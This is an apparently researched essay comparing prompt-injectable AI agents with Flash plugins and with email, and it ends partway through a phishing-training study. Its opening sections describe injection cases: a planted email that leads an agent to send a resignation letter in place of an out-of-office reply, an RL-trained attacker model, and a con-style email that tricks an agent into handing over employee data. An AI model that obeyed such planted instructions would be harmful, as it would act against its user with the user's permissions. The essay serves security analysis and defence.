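# Will AI agents open to prompt injection be replaced like browser plugins or kept like email?

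## The two comparisons and the three possible outcomes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for a user, such as opening web pages, filling in forms or sending email. Outsiders can take control of an agent by placing instructions in the material it reads. This technique is called prompt injection, and nobody has found a complete remedy. Some observers compare agents to Flash and other browser plugins, separate pieces of software that browsers loaded to show content they could not handle themselves. Browser makers eventually removed them. Others compare agents to email, which people still use despite decades of fraud.

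### Agents, untrusted content and injection

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, gives an official one: at least one generative model, plus software that gives the model tools for taking actions at its own discretion. With these tools, a misled agent might move the user's money, whereas a misled chatbot would give the user a bad answer.

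Much of the argument concerns agentic browsers, which are web browsers with a built-in agent that can read pages and often act on them. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, for example, has an agent mode in which the model views pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser, where the user may already be logged in to email, shops and a bank.

Nearly everything such an agent reads is untrusted content, meaning text or images from anyone other than the user or the agent's developer. A website's reputation is a poor guide to who wrote the text on it. Eric Lawrence, who works on security software at Microsoft, points out in *AI Injection Attacks* (text/plain, 2025) that respectable sites are full of comments, advertisements and snippets from elsewhere, so a list of approved sites would not keep strangers' text away from the agent. An email inbox is the clearest example of untrusted content, since anyone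 who knows the address can send text to it.

Indirect prompt injection, or injection for short, is an attack that places instructions in untrusted content so that an agent reading it obeys the attacker. It works because current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and the data for the task in one input, as NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains. The attacker puts a command in what looks like ordinary data, such as an email or a web page. If the model treats the command as the user's, the agent carries it out with the user's permissions. Whether any model could reliably tell instructions from data is a separate dispute. Lawrence calls the hijacked agent a confused deputy, an older computer security term for a program tricked into using its privileges by someone who lacks them.

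### The resignation letter

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) gives a worked example. The attacker sends the user an email that instructs an AI agent to write to the user's chief executive and resign on the user's behalf. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent comes across the planted email, treats its instructions as authoritative and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

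It's hard to see what the user did wrong. The attack worked without the user clicking a link or opening an attachment. OpenAI advises people to give agents specific tasks rather than broad ones such as handling all their email, but "draft an out-of-office reply" is already specific. OpenAI also says its agents ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as sending an email, but its account of the demonstration does not mention the agent asking for it.

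That email came from a language model that OpenAI had trained to find injections, not from a criminal. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successes and failures. This automated attacker proposed an email, a simulator ran the target agent against it and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and the attacker revised its attempt over several rounds. Outsiders do not see those reasoning records, so OpenAI's attacker had an advantage that a real attacker would lack. The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how often it happens to people.

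OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against what its attacker had found. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that the updated agent catches this particular email and asks the user how to proceed. OpenAI does not claim to have stopped every such attack, and says that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult. A deterministic safeguard is a limit that ordinary code enforces, whatever the language model outputs. Training a model to be warier does not provide such a limit.

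### Flash, early browsers, or scams

The Flash comparison comes from *Agentic Browser Security*, a review of 2025 by the cloud security company Wiz. Wiz asks which of two periods in browser history is repeating itself. It says Flash was so structurally porous that the industry abandoned it, while the flaws in early browsers were growing pains that layers of sandboxing (running risky code where it can reach little else) eventually dealt with. Wiz does not choose between the two, but its advice leans towards the early-browser comparison, because it tells readers to give agents a separate browser profile and low-stakes tasks, and argues against avoiding the technology forever.

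Both comparisons have some support. Wiz states that someone can manipulate an agent for as long as it works on untrusted web content. That sounds like a design fault rather than a bug that a patch will fix, which favours the comparison with Flash. On the other side, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) traces much of the danger to missing barriers between parts of the system. An injection alone can plant false information in the chat history. If the agent can also send data out, the attacker can read that history, and if it also has tools that fetch the user's private data, the attacker can take that too. Each step depends on a connection that a designer could cut, and browser engineers have long experience of cutting such connections.

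Lawrence's history of injection attacks also supports the early-browser reading. Computers keep programs and data in the same memory, and attackers learned to pass off data as program code. Chip makers responded with a feature that marks the two more clearly. Web pages mix text with scripts, and attackers exploited that too, so browser makers restricted which scripts may run. In both cases, engineers kept the mixing but limited it. Lawrence admits not knowing whether language models allow an equivalent restriction, and how well the precedent applies depends on that.

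Wiz's two alternatives leave out a third possibility, that the flaw stays and people keep using agents anyway, as they do with email. In its December 2025 post, OpenAI likened injection to scams and social engineering (manipulating people instead of machines) and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a standing explainer for users, calls injection a type of social engineering and compares it to phishing emails, which trick people into giving away sensitive information. Email stays dangerous because its purpose is to let people read messages from strangers, and an agent that reads someone's email serves the same purpose.

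In October 2025, OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, had made a different comparison, to computer viruses in the early 2000s, and concluded that everyone should learn responsible use. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison replied that the average user never really learned to avoid viruses, and that the fight against them has gone much better on mobile phones, whose makers tightly restrict what software can do. If he is right, the virus comparison supports restricting agents but gives little support for educating their users.

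### Does the scam comparison excuse the maker?

The Decoder, a news site about AI, called OpenAI's comparison misleading. It argued that phishing exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, whereas injection exploits a technical fault in the architecture of language models. Users can learn to spot a scam, but they can't repair a model, so that job falls to OpenAI. By treating the two as alike, the company either shifts responsibility onto users or suggests that agents can be excused for falling for scams because people do too.

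OpenAI's own guidance gives this some support, since it asks users to keep the agent logged out where possible, review confirmation requests carefully and word their instructions narrowly. Willison, writing two months before The Decoder, said that leaving such security decisions to users was an unfair burden on almost any of them. He also noted that an AI system, unlike a friend who borrows a logged-in browser, faces no social consequences for abusing that access.

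Agents are also easier to fool than the people in the comparison. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. Workers refuse because they have instincts about risk, a sense of who is asking, and procedures for passing odd requests to a manager. Schneier and Raghavan argue that language models lack the human reflex to stop when something feels off, and fall for flattery and false urgency that would not fool a child. So even if injection is a kind of scam, it may work more often on agents than scams do on people.

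The Decoder's argument is weak on phishing, because training users has not solved that problem either. Shostack + Friends Blog quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that advice to avoid bad links still isn't working, since people need to click unfamiliar links to do their jobs and spotting a phish "is not their job". Infosecurity Magazine reports that the centre still thinks training is worthwhile, but expects technical measures put in place by the organisation to reduce successful attacks significantly. Schneier made a similar point about luxury hotels in November 2026, in an item collected under Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "fraud"*. Attackers used a fake booking request to get into a reservations inbox, then had fraudulent refunds approved. Staff whose job is answering strangers' emails cannot follow a rule against clicking, and it becomes convenient to blame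 them. If this is the lesson of decades of phishing, the scam comparison implies that the burden falls on whoever builds the system.

OpenAI had drawn roughly that lesson by March 2026, in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, and the employer expects the worker to be fooled sometimes, so a separate system caps the refunds. OpenAI wants agents to have similar limits. It argues that the comparison fits because the most effective injections now resemble a con, whereas early ones were blunt commands. One email that outside researchers reported in 2025 posed as a friendly follow-up about a company restructuring and mentioned in passing that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to fetch employee details and submit them to a "compliance validation system". It worked in half of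 OpenAI's tests with one particular user request. To catch such a message, a filter would have to recognise a lie, often without the context to do so.

The Decoder is right about who can fix the fault. But OpenAI's comparison includes a forecast that attacks will still sometimes succeed, and that could be correct regardless of who should pay for the damage.

### Three outcomes

| Outcome | What becomes of an agent that handles email | What an observer would see |
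| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement | Something safer does the same work, and makers remove the risky feature. A mail program might set the out-of-office reply from a form, with no model reading the inbox. | Agents that read strangers' text while holding a user's permissions disappear from products, and users still get the work done. |
| Containment | The feature stays, and enforced limits bound the harm an attack can do. Code might let the agent edit the out-of-office setting and block any attempt to send a letter. | Injections still fool models, but makers can state in advance the worst that a fooled agent can do. |
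| Permanent tolerance | The feature stays, attacks go on succeeding at some rate, and people accept and manage the losses. A few resignation letters go out, followed by apologies. | Makers report how many attacks they stop, and set no firm ceiling on the damage from the rest. |

Containment and tolerance are easy to confuse because makers following either path will announce improvements. The usual measure of progress is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wants. If training cuts that rate from ten in a hundred to one in a hundred, the one that gets through can still empty the same account, so this is tolerance with fewer successful attacks. Under containment, the account could not lose more than a set sum even if an attacker completely fooled the model. By this test, the main programme in OpenAI's December 2025 post, finding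 attacks and training against them, is tolerance, and the refund cap in its March 2026 post is containment.

Confirmation requests fall in between. Code can guarantee that the request appears before an agent sends an email, but the protection depends on a person reading it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users who passively click through may create only an illusion of oversight. A ban also does not count as replacement unless something else takes over the work.

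### What decides between them

Agents open to prompt injection can be replaced only if their work can be done without the risky part, which is the combination of reading strangers' text and being able to act for the user. Some tasks don't need both. Setting an out-of-office reply doesn't require reading incoming mail, and a product built to do it without opening the inbox would never have read the planted email. Summarising unread messages does require reading them. In Lawrence's example, a user wants a restaurant table booked, flowers ordered and a calendar reminder emailed to a spouse, and an agent without access to the user's data and logins would be much safer but couldn't do the job. Whether replacement is possible therefore depends on the task, and the outcome may differ between tasks.

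Replacement also requires a substitute good enough that people move to it. Logged-out browsing, which Willison calls very smart, is a partial substitute, since an agent can research a holiday that way but can't answer email. Schneier and Raghavan suggest agents with narrow training, such as one that understands food orders and refers everything else to a manager. They think an agent can have any two of speed, intelligence and security, but not all three. Someone who bought an agent to do many kinds of task may not regard a narrow one as the same product.

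Someone must also be able to switch the old feature off. Each maker can disable its own agent, but Lawrence describes an arms race in which every company fears that a less cautious rival will win the market, and a maker that withdrew alone might lose its users. Removal across the industry would require several makers to withdraw their agents together, or enough pressure from customers or authorities to make them do so.

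Where the feature survives, whether it is contained or tolerated depends on how much harm remains possible once limits are in place. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the same injection may do little to a tightly sandboxed agent with narrow permissions, yet leak data or alter systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords. But tighter limits also make agents less useful. Containment can last if agents stay useful under limits that reduce the worst case to a nuisance. If useful agents need enough freedom to cause someone ruinous harm, limits alone won't be enough, and users will have to decide whether the convenience is worth the occasional disaster.

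## How browser plugins came to be replaced

Removing plugins from desktop browsers took more than seven years. It began in September 2013, when Google announced that Chrome would drop an older type of plugin, and ended in January 2021, when Chrome and Firefox stopped loading Flash. Attackers were exploiting plugins for most of that time, so danger alone can't explain the timing. The order in which plugins were removed and the reasons given for removing them are better evidence of the cause.

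Most plugins connected to the browser through NPAPI, an interface that Netscape designed in the 1990s. It let outside software take over part of a web page to play a film or run a game. According to Google's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013), video and audio on web pages first reached a mainstream audience this way. In *Clarifications on Flash Player for Mobile Browsers, the Flash Platform* (2011), Chambers, a long-standing Adobe employee, described a cycle in which Flash introduced a feature, browser makers built in their own version once it proved popular, and Adobe moved on to the next thing. So web standards were replacing plugin features well before anyone set a date for removing plugins.

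### Phones went first

Apple kept Flash off the iPhone, and its chief executive, Steve Jobs, gave six reasons in an open letter, *Thoughts on Flash* (Jobs, 2010). Flash belonged entirely to Adobe. Most web video was available without it. It crashed, ran badly on phones and had a poor security record. It drained batteries, since an iPhone could play video for up to 10 hours with its decoding chip but for less than 5 with the software decoding that most Flash sites required. It was designed for mice rather than touchscreens. Finally, and most important to Jobs, Apple did not want another company's software to come between it and its app developers. The letter has only one sentence specifically about security, which cites Symantec's finding that Flash had one of the worst records of 2009.

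Adobe's chief executive disputed the battery claim and blamed Apple's software for the crashes, according to Cult of Mac. The article also cites Bob Burrough, a former Apple manager, for the claim that Apple had explored putting Flash on the iPhone, and reports that Jobs did not trust Adobe to fix its security problems. If so, security may have mattered more inside Apple than the letter suggests.

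In November 2011 Adobe stopped developing the Flash plugin for phone browsers. Chambers gave reasons unrelated to security: Apple would never allow the plugin on its phones, HTML5 (the new web standard) was already as widespread on phones as Flash was on desktops, phone users looked for games in app stores, and the plugin needed separate engineering work for many combinations of phone, chip and operating system.

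Sources disagree about how much credit Apple deserves. Roselli (2011), in *Flash Isn’t Going Away, Except from Your Mobile*, told readers to stop crediting Apple, because Adobe had long been unable to make a small enough player for mobile devices. An analyst in eWeek's *Adobe Phasing Out Flash Player, Will End Support in 2020* did credit Apple, saying that developers were moving to phones, especially the iPhone, and that Apple's refusal to support Flash pushed them towards native apps.

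Both explanations can be right. Chambers pointed out that rich content needed an HTML5 version to work in all phone browsers, so it made more sense to build only that version than to build a Flash one as well. This would have been true even if Adobe's player had run perfectly on every phone that supported it. The player was also weak, which removed the remaining reason to use Flash on phones.

### What took over each job

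HTML5 is the version of the web's page language that added built-in video and audio, though people also use the name for related graphics and scripting standards. The World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes web standards, finished it in October 2014. That date probably mattered less than it sounds, because Apple was already shipping HTML5 on its phones in 2010. Adobe called it universally supported on major mobile devices in a 2011 statement, reproduced in Streaming Media's *Adobe to Discontinue Development of Flash Player on Mobile Devices*. Desktops lagged because developers there still had to support old browsers.

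Browser makers told website owners what to use instead of plugins. Much of the table below comes from Mozilla's *Reducing Adobe Flash Usage in Firefox* (2016). The advice on games and advertising comes from Laforge's post for the Chrome team, *So long, and thanks for all the Flash* (2017).

| Job that plugins did | What took it over |
| --- | --- |
| Video and audio | Playback built into the browser. By mid-2015 YouTube used an HTML5 player by default. |
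| Animation and graphics | HTML5, CSS3 (the web's styling language) and WebGL, a standard for 3D graphics |
| Games | The same graphics standards, plus WebAssembly, which lets pages run demanding programs quickly. On phones, apps. |
| Copy-protected films | Decryption modules inside the browser, such as Google Widevine and Adobe Primetime |
| Access to the microphone, camera and clipboard | Browser features that a page's scripts can call on |
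| Advertising, and checking whether an advert was on screen | HTML adverts, and a browser feature called Intersection Observer |

Games were slower to move than video. Mozilla's *Firefox Roadmap for Flash End-of-Life* (2017) cites a finding by Kongregate, a games site, that HTML games had gone from none of its game updates in 2010 to half of them in 2017. About half the updates on that site therefore still used something else when Adobe announced the end of Flash. Google had likewise admitted in 2013 that web standards were not yet sufficient for every use, but it offered stopgaps and set a date for dropping the old interface anyway. Browser makers were willing to act once a substitute covered most uses and was still improving, and they sometimes timed a restriction to coincide with the arrival of a replacement. Mozilla, for example, planned to block Flash used for measuring adverts in the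 same release that added Intersection Observer to Firefox.

### The most attacked plugin lasted longest

Google's 2013 case against NPAPI was that it had become a leading cause of hangs, crashes, security incidents and complicated code. Google also estimated that only six NPAPI plugins had reached more than 5% of Chrome users in the previous month. From January 2014 Chrome blocked these plugins by default, with a temporary exception for the most popular. Schuh (2014), in *The Final Countdown for NPAPI*, published the share of users who launched each one in a month:

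| Plugin | September 2013 | October 2014 | Share of its users lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Earth | 9.1% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Unity (games) | 9.1% | 1.9% | 79% |
| Java | 8.9% | 3.7% | 58% |
| Facebook video | 6% | 3% | 50% |
| Silverlight (Microsoft) | 15% | 11% | 27% |
| Google Talk | 8.7% | 7% | 20% |

Google went ahead with removing the plugin interface NPAPI even though about one user in nine still used Silverlight. Chrome dropped NPAPI in April 2015, and Microsoft launched its Edge browser without it that July, as VentureBeat reported. Google had originally expected to finish before the end of 2014, and its revised plan let organisations switch the interface back on until September 2015. Mozilla also postponed its deadline, from the end of 2016 to March 2017, and planned to keep supporting Java and Silverlight until early 2018 in an edition of Firefox that updated less often.

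None of this applied to Flash. In Chrome, this was partly because the built-in version of Flash did not use NPAPI. Firefox's version did, but Mozilla made an exception because, according to its *NPAPI Plugins in Firefox* (2015), Flash was "still a common part of the Web experience for most users".

Flash was also the plugin that attackers used most. Microsoft (2016) reported that Java accounted for almost half of the objects it detected on malicious web pages in some quarters of 2014. Java fell to negligible levels by the end of 2015, after its maker began requiring signed programs and Internet Explorer began blocking outdated plugin controls. Flash accounted for between 93.3% and 99.2% of detections in each quarter of 2015. Its share rose partly because Java's fell, so the rise doesn't show that attacks on Flash became more numerous. Even so, Mozilla announced its exception for Flash in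 October 2015, when Flash made up nearly all detections. A plugin's fate seems to have depended more on how many people used it than on how dangerous it was.

For years, companies responded to plugins' security problems by repairing the software. In 2015 Mozilla blocked Flash by default after the discovery of more zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix), then lifted the block once Adobe issued a patch, according to Silicon UK. Google, which shipped Flash inside Chrome, hardened the way Flash used memory, and eWeek reports that Google's engineers called the contest with attackers a game of "cat and mouse". OpenAI follows a similar cycle when it finds injections and retrains its agent against them. Flash's history suggests that such a cycle is weak evidence of whether a feature will last, since it can continue for years before the feature is removed.

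### From click-to-play to the cut-off

Browser makers phased out Flash by making it gradually more awkward to use. Fortune (2016) reported that Chrome began blocking Flash adverts by default in autumn 2015. In August 2016 Google announced that Chrome would block Flash running in the background from September and use HTML5 by default from December, after which sites had to ask the user's permission to run Flash. Firefox started blocking some invisible Flash that August and planned to introduce click-to-play in 2017, which keeps a plugin idle until the user chooses to run it.

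At this stage Google and Mozilla mostly cited performance. Google promised faster pages and longer battery life. Mozilla expected its first block to reduce Flash crashes and hangs by up to 10%, and listed security alongside battery life and speed. The change was slower than the press suggested. Chrome stopped loading Flash more than four years after *Yes, Google Chrome Is Dumping Adobe Flash This Year* (Hackett, 2016) announced that its end was near.

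On 25 July 2017 Adobe announced that it would stop updating and distributing Flash at the end of 2020. Adobe's *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content* attributes the decision entirely to open standards, which had matured and could now do most of what plugins had pioneered, and does not mention security as a reason. Google's announcement the same day cited security, along with speed, power use and open web technologies' ability to work on phones.

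Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome* reports that the share of desktop Chrome users who visited a site with Flash each day fell from 80% in 2014 to 17% in 2017. By early 2018 it was under 8%, according to a talk by Google's Parisa Tabriz reported in The Loop's *Flash usage declines from 80% in 2014 to under 8% today* (2018).

Those numbers overstate how much people needed Flash. Business Insider's *Google just put the nail in Adobe Flash's coffin* quotes a 2016 statement by Google that more than 90% of Flash on the web loaded out of sight, for purposes such as page analytics. Many of the 80% would have used Flash without knowing it, and lost nothing they cared about when it disappeared.

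The cause of the fall is also unclear. Google presented it as a trend among websites, but some of it came after Chrome had started blocking Flash adverts and hidden Flash, which gave publishers a strong reason to switch. Recorded Future, a security company, asked whether Chrome's default caused Flash's decline or resulted from it, but did not answer. The share of websites using Flash, which does not depend on what Chrome users load, also fell, from 28.5% in early 2011 to 2.2% in January 2021, according to W3Techs figures in iGuRu's *Chrome 88*. This suggests that publishers did move away from Flash, but not how many did so only because browser makers pushed them.

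According to Slashdot's *End of Flash*, Chrome planned to turn Flash off by default in July 2019 and remove it in December 2020. Firefox's schedule was similar. PC Gamer's *Google Chrome finally kills off Adobe Flash* reported that Safari dropped Flash in September 2020, and Chrome and Firefox followed in January 2021. Besides withdrawing support, Adobe blocked Flash content from running in its player from 12 January 2021, which stopped it even in browsers that would still have loaded it.

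### What made removal possible

Browser plugins were replaced mainly because websites had a substitute in HTML5. Browser makers could tell websites to use it instead, and Adobe cited it when it decided to end Flash. AI agents have partial substitutes, such as logged-out browsing or a form that sets an out-of-office reply, but these can do a smaller share of an agent's work than HTML5 could do of Flash's.

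As plugin use fell, each further restriction caused less disruption, and the restrictions probably reduced use further. Click-to-play could have this effect because it inconvenienced websites as well as users. A publisher whose video required a permission request could remove the request by rewriting the page in HTML5. Confirmation requests in an AI agent look similar, but no publisher has the same power to make them unnecessary. People who send emails can't rewrite them so that an agent no longer has to read them.

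Removing plugins also required someone who could switch them off. Few companies made the major desktop browsers, and Chrome alone had about half of desktop users in 2016, according to an estimate in Business Insider. These companies phased out Flash on similar schedules, and Adobe says it coordinated the timing with some of them. The timing mattered because a browser that dropped Flash alone in 2014 would have looked broken on sites that most of its users visited every day, while rival browsers still worked.

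New products were an exception to this. Apple could keep Flash off the iPhone, even though it was everywhere on desktops, because iPhone owners had never had it on their phones. Microsoft launched Edge without NPAPI plugins, and Mozilla decided to launch its new 64-bit Firefox for Windows without plugin support, reasoning that new platforms had no existing plugin users to look after. Leaving out a risky feature is much easier than removing it later. If the same holds for agents, makers will find it harder to withdraw an ability such as acting on email once people have organised their work around it.

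Adobe's agreement was useful, but the other cases suggest that browser makers could have managed without it. Apple had shut Flash out over Adobe's objections, and Google set its own timetable for ending NPAPI support. Adobe supplied security patches until the last day of support, then blocked Flash content with a switch inside the player. Agreeing was easier for Adobe because it made money from the tools people used to create content. By 2011 it was moving staff and money to HTML5, and its 2017 notice promoted its animation software as a way to make HTML5 content. A company that sells an AI agent would give up more by agreeing to its replacement, unless it also sold the replacement.

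The notice period lasted nearly three and a half years and followed earlier signals, so large publishers had time to move. Some organisations still missed the deadline.

### What remained after removal

A railway depot in the Chinese city of Dalian lost access to its dispatch system on 12 January 2021, when Adobe's block on Flash took effect. Staff spent 20 hours restoring an old version and published a triumphant minute-by-minute account, which they later deleted. A later statement, cited in a TechNode article carried by Zeus News, said that only newer computers had the problem and no trains were affected. The article also describes Flash as still widely used in the Chinese government. Adobe has since had an official distributor for mainland China, named in its *Update on Flash Player EOL*.

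South Africa's tax agency, SARS, had moved most of its critical forms to HTML5 before the deadline, starting with the taxes that produced the most forms. SARS (2021) apologised for the disruption to the rest. On 24 January, it released its own browser that could still run Flash (SARS, *Update on Adobe Flash player issues*, 2021). It began retiring that browser in December 2021, once staff had converted every form. The agency finished in eleven months what it had left undone during the notice period, so the cut-off itself seems to have helped make people move. A reader commenting on Krebs on Security (2017) said that another workplace had banned Flash for new projects since 2012, but people there still used it all the time.

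Adobe made provision for businesses that would not move off Flash. According to its page for business customers, administrators could list the domains where Flash would still play, at their own risk, and could buy support from a company called HARMAN. TechCentral.ie quotes HARMAN as offering security updates "until the end of 2023 and beyond". Adobe says HARMAN's services could include applications that load only specified Flash content, and installers for use inside an organisation's own network. These measures contain the risk, because the old software keeps running but strangers can no longer easily send it anything. An agent that read only documents written by its owner's company would be similarly protected, but one that answered the company's email would not.

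Open standards did not fully replace plugins for playing copy-protected film. Distributors want viewers to be able to watch a film but not copy it, so the software that decrypts it has to keep secrets from the viewer, which fully open software can't do. Browsers instead gained a standard way to call closed decryption modules, and Mozilla presented two of them, Primetime and Widevine, as alternatives to plugin video. These modules are close to plugins themselves, since they come from outside companies and handle content the browser can't handle alone. The main difference is that Flash could run any program a web page supplied, while a decryption module has one narrow job.

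The largest risk that remained after plugins were replaced is the code that runs in web pages. Much of what Flash did for games, animation and advertising now depends on scripts written in JavaScript, which are also programs from strangers. Attackers shifted to the browser too. The number of Chrome flaws known to have been exploited in real attacks rose from two in 2019 to eight in 2020 and 14 in 2021, according to SecurityWeek's *14 Chrome Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in Attacks in 2021*, which reports that Google gave the end of Flash as one reason. Google's security researchers found a group attacking Chrome users in early 2020, and Glazunov (2021) reports that every Chrome flaw the group used was in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript.

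These counts do not show that users became less safe. Google (2022) thinks some of the rise came from better detection and more openness among browser makers. It also argues that attackers now need more flaws for the same result, because Chrome keeps websites in separate processes and a single flaw is almost never enough to do serious harm. Google is judging its own product, but later figures fit its account reasonably well. Google (2023) reported a drop in browser zero-days in 2022. It attributed the drop to new browser defences and to attackers choosing methods that need no click from the victim and usually target other software. Malwarebytes' *Zero-day attacks on browsers and smartphones drop, says Google* (2025) describes a further decline.

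Browser makers removed Flash but kept the activity that had made it dangerous, running code from unknown websites, and moved it into software they controlled and could confine. For websites this was replacement, because something safer did the same work, though from an attacker's point of view it looks more like containment. Anyone who predicts that agents will be replaced as Flash was should say whether they expect agents to stop acting on what strangers write or to keep doing so within better limits.

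### How much the precedent can prove

Flash, Java, Silverlight and the other plugins are close to being a single case, because they ran in the same few browsers and were replaced by the same family of standards within the same decade. Most of the conditions for removal were present together by the end, so it is hard to know which were necessary. The few differences between the plugins suggest that browser makers didn't need the owner's consent, and that they could remove a plugin while a tenth of users still launched it every month. The differences don't show whether a plugin could have been removed without a substitute, because browser makers never tried that with a popular one.

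Using plugins as a precedent also introduces selection bias. People discuss them because they disappeared, but email and web page scripts have carried attacks for decades and are still in use. Knowing what the removed features had in common isn't enough to estimate the odds that a risky feature will be removed.

Even the people who knew Flash best were unsure where it was heading. In November 2011 Chambers expected the plugin to stay important for advanced video and games on desktops for the foreseeable future, and described Adobe's commitment to it as long-term. Adobe announced the plugin's end less than six years later. Jobs, who had an interest in the outcome, had predicted in 2010 that the new open standards would win on PCs too. A similar reversal could happen with agents, so the lack of a full substitute in 2026 doesn't prove there will never be one. But the substitute Jobs favored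 was already running on every iPhone, while those for agents that read the open web are still only proposals and prototypes.

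## Why email and web page scripts were kept despite their risks

Email and web page scripts outlived plugins because the features that make them risky also make them useful. Strangers can write to anyone's email address, and a website can run a program on a visitor's computer without the visitor installing anything. Browser makers have mostly contained the risk from scripts, so people can routinely open unknown websites with little danger. Email has gained many layers of protection, but attacks through it still cost users billions of dollars a year, so it is much closer to a risk that people permanently tolerate.

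### Email has to accept strangers

A business publishes its email address so that strangers, such as new customers and job applicants, can write to it. A mail system that delivered only messages from approved senders would block a lot of fraud, but the business would then need another channel for first contact, and fraudsters would use that one too. Workplace chat has replaced email for many conversations between colleagues, who already know each other, but it can't easily replace email for first contact.

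Nobody could switch email off the way browser makers switched off Flash, because email is a set of open standards and many organisations run their own mail servers. A provider that stopped accepting outside mail would cut off its own customers and leave everyone else's email working.

Approving senders in advance would also miss some of the most costly fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes an elderly buyer in Missouri who was about to close on a property and received a compromised email, supposedly from the title company, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. If criminals had taken over the company's real account, a list of approved senders would have let the message through.

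### What each layer stops and misses

Mail providers instead added checks, each aimed at a particular kind of abuse. The oldest is the spam filter, which scores a message on factors such as its wording, its links and the sender's past behaviour.

Forged addresses needed a different remedy. Email's original design let a sender put any address in the "From" line, much as anyone can write any return address on an envelope. Three standards now work together against this:

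- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature. The receiver checks it against a key that the signing domain has published, which shows that this domain vouched for the message and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way.
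- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties these checks to the address the reader sees. SPF alone checks a return address that most readers never look at, and a DKIM signature can belong to some other domain. DMARC requires at least one of them to pass for the domain in the "From" line, and lets that domain's owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject whatever fails.

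The three standards establish which domain a message came from, but a criminal can easily imitate or borrow an honest domain. If a criminal sends a message as accounts@bank.example from an ordinary rented server, and the bank has asked receivers to reject messages that fail the checks, the message should never arrive. The criminal can still pass every check by registering bank-accounts.example and setting up all three standards correctly, or by using a stolen password to send from a real bank employee's account.

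| Layer | What it stops | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam and phishing filters | Bulk mail, and messages that resemble known attacks | A short, plausible message written for one recipient |
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Forged addresses at domains whose owners ask for rejection | Lookalike domains, and real accounts that criminals control |
| Blocked attachments | Programs and other file types that could infect a computer | An ordinary document, such as an invoice with the criminal's bank details |
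| Link checks | Pages that the provider already recognises as dangerous | New pages, and messages with no link in them |

These layers work very well by the providers' own figures. Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of phishing and malware attempts. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* gives the same rate with spam included, and adds that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. At those rates, up to about 10,000 unwanted messages a minute, or 14 million a day, could still get through, though most of them are presumably ordinary spam.

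Microsoft reported a miss rate of 0.003% for malicious email and said it wrongly blocked 0.001% of clean email, according to Campus Technology's *Email Security Transparency Dashboard Added to Office 365 Defender* (2025). Wrongful blocking limits how strict filters can be, because a filter that stopped every fraudulent invoice would also stop many genuine ones.

Companies measure these rates on their own products, and the counts can't include fraud that nobody notices. Microsoft (2026) also compared its filter with competitors' by counting the serious threats each missed per 1,000 users between February and April 2026. Microsoft's product missed 59% fewer than the next-best gateway, a filter that screens mail before delivery, but every product let some through.

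### The fraud that gets through

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager, supplier or lawyer, often from that person's real account, and asks for a payment. The message may contain nothing a technical check can detect, because only its claims are false. Most of the money leaves by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop. The FBI figures for the past three years are below, with averages and shares calculated from its totals.

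| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss | Share of all losses reported to the centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 | 24% |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 | 17% |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 | 15% |

Only investment fraud cost victims more in 2025. Losses in complaints filed under malware, which attachment blocking is meant to stop, came to $19 million. The comparison is rough because malware is often one step in a theft that the FBI records under another heading, and the figures leave out victims who never complained. Still, it fits the idea that email's defences have worked much better against malicious software than against persuasive messages.

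Reported losses from business email compromise rose by about 3% between 2023 and 2025, while those from all internet crime rose by about two thirds. Filters may have held the fraud back, or criminals may have found investment scams more profitable, but the totals don't show which.

### What training people added

If the remaining attacks work on people, training people seems the obvious response. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested phishing training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The hospital system sent simulated phishing emails on about one day a month in eight of the months between January and October 2023. It used ten different emails and randomised the order in which employees received them.

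The hospital also randomly assigned every employee to one of five groups of roughly 3,950 people. In the control group, anyone who clicked the link saw an ordinary error page. In each of the other four groups, clicking led to a different version of a training page, which was either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about the email the person had just fallen for.

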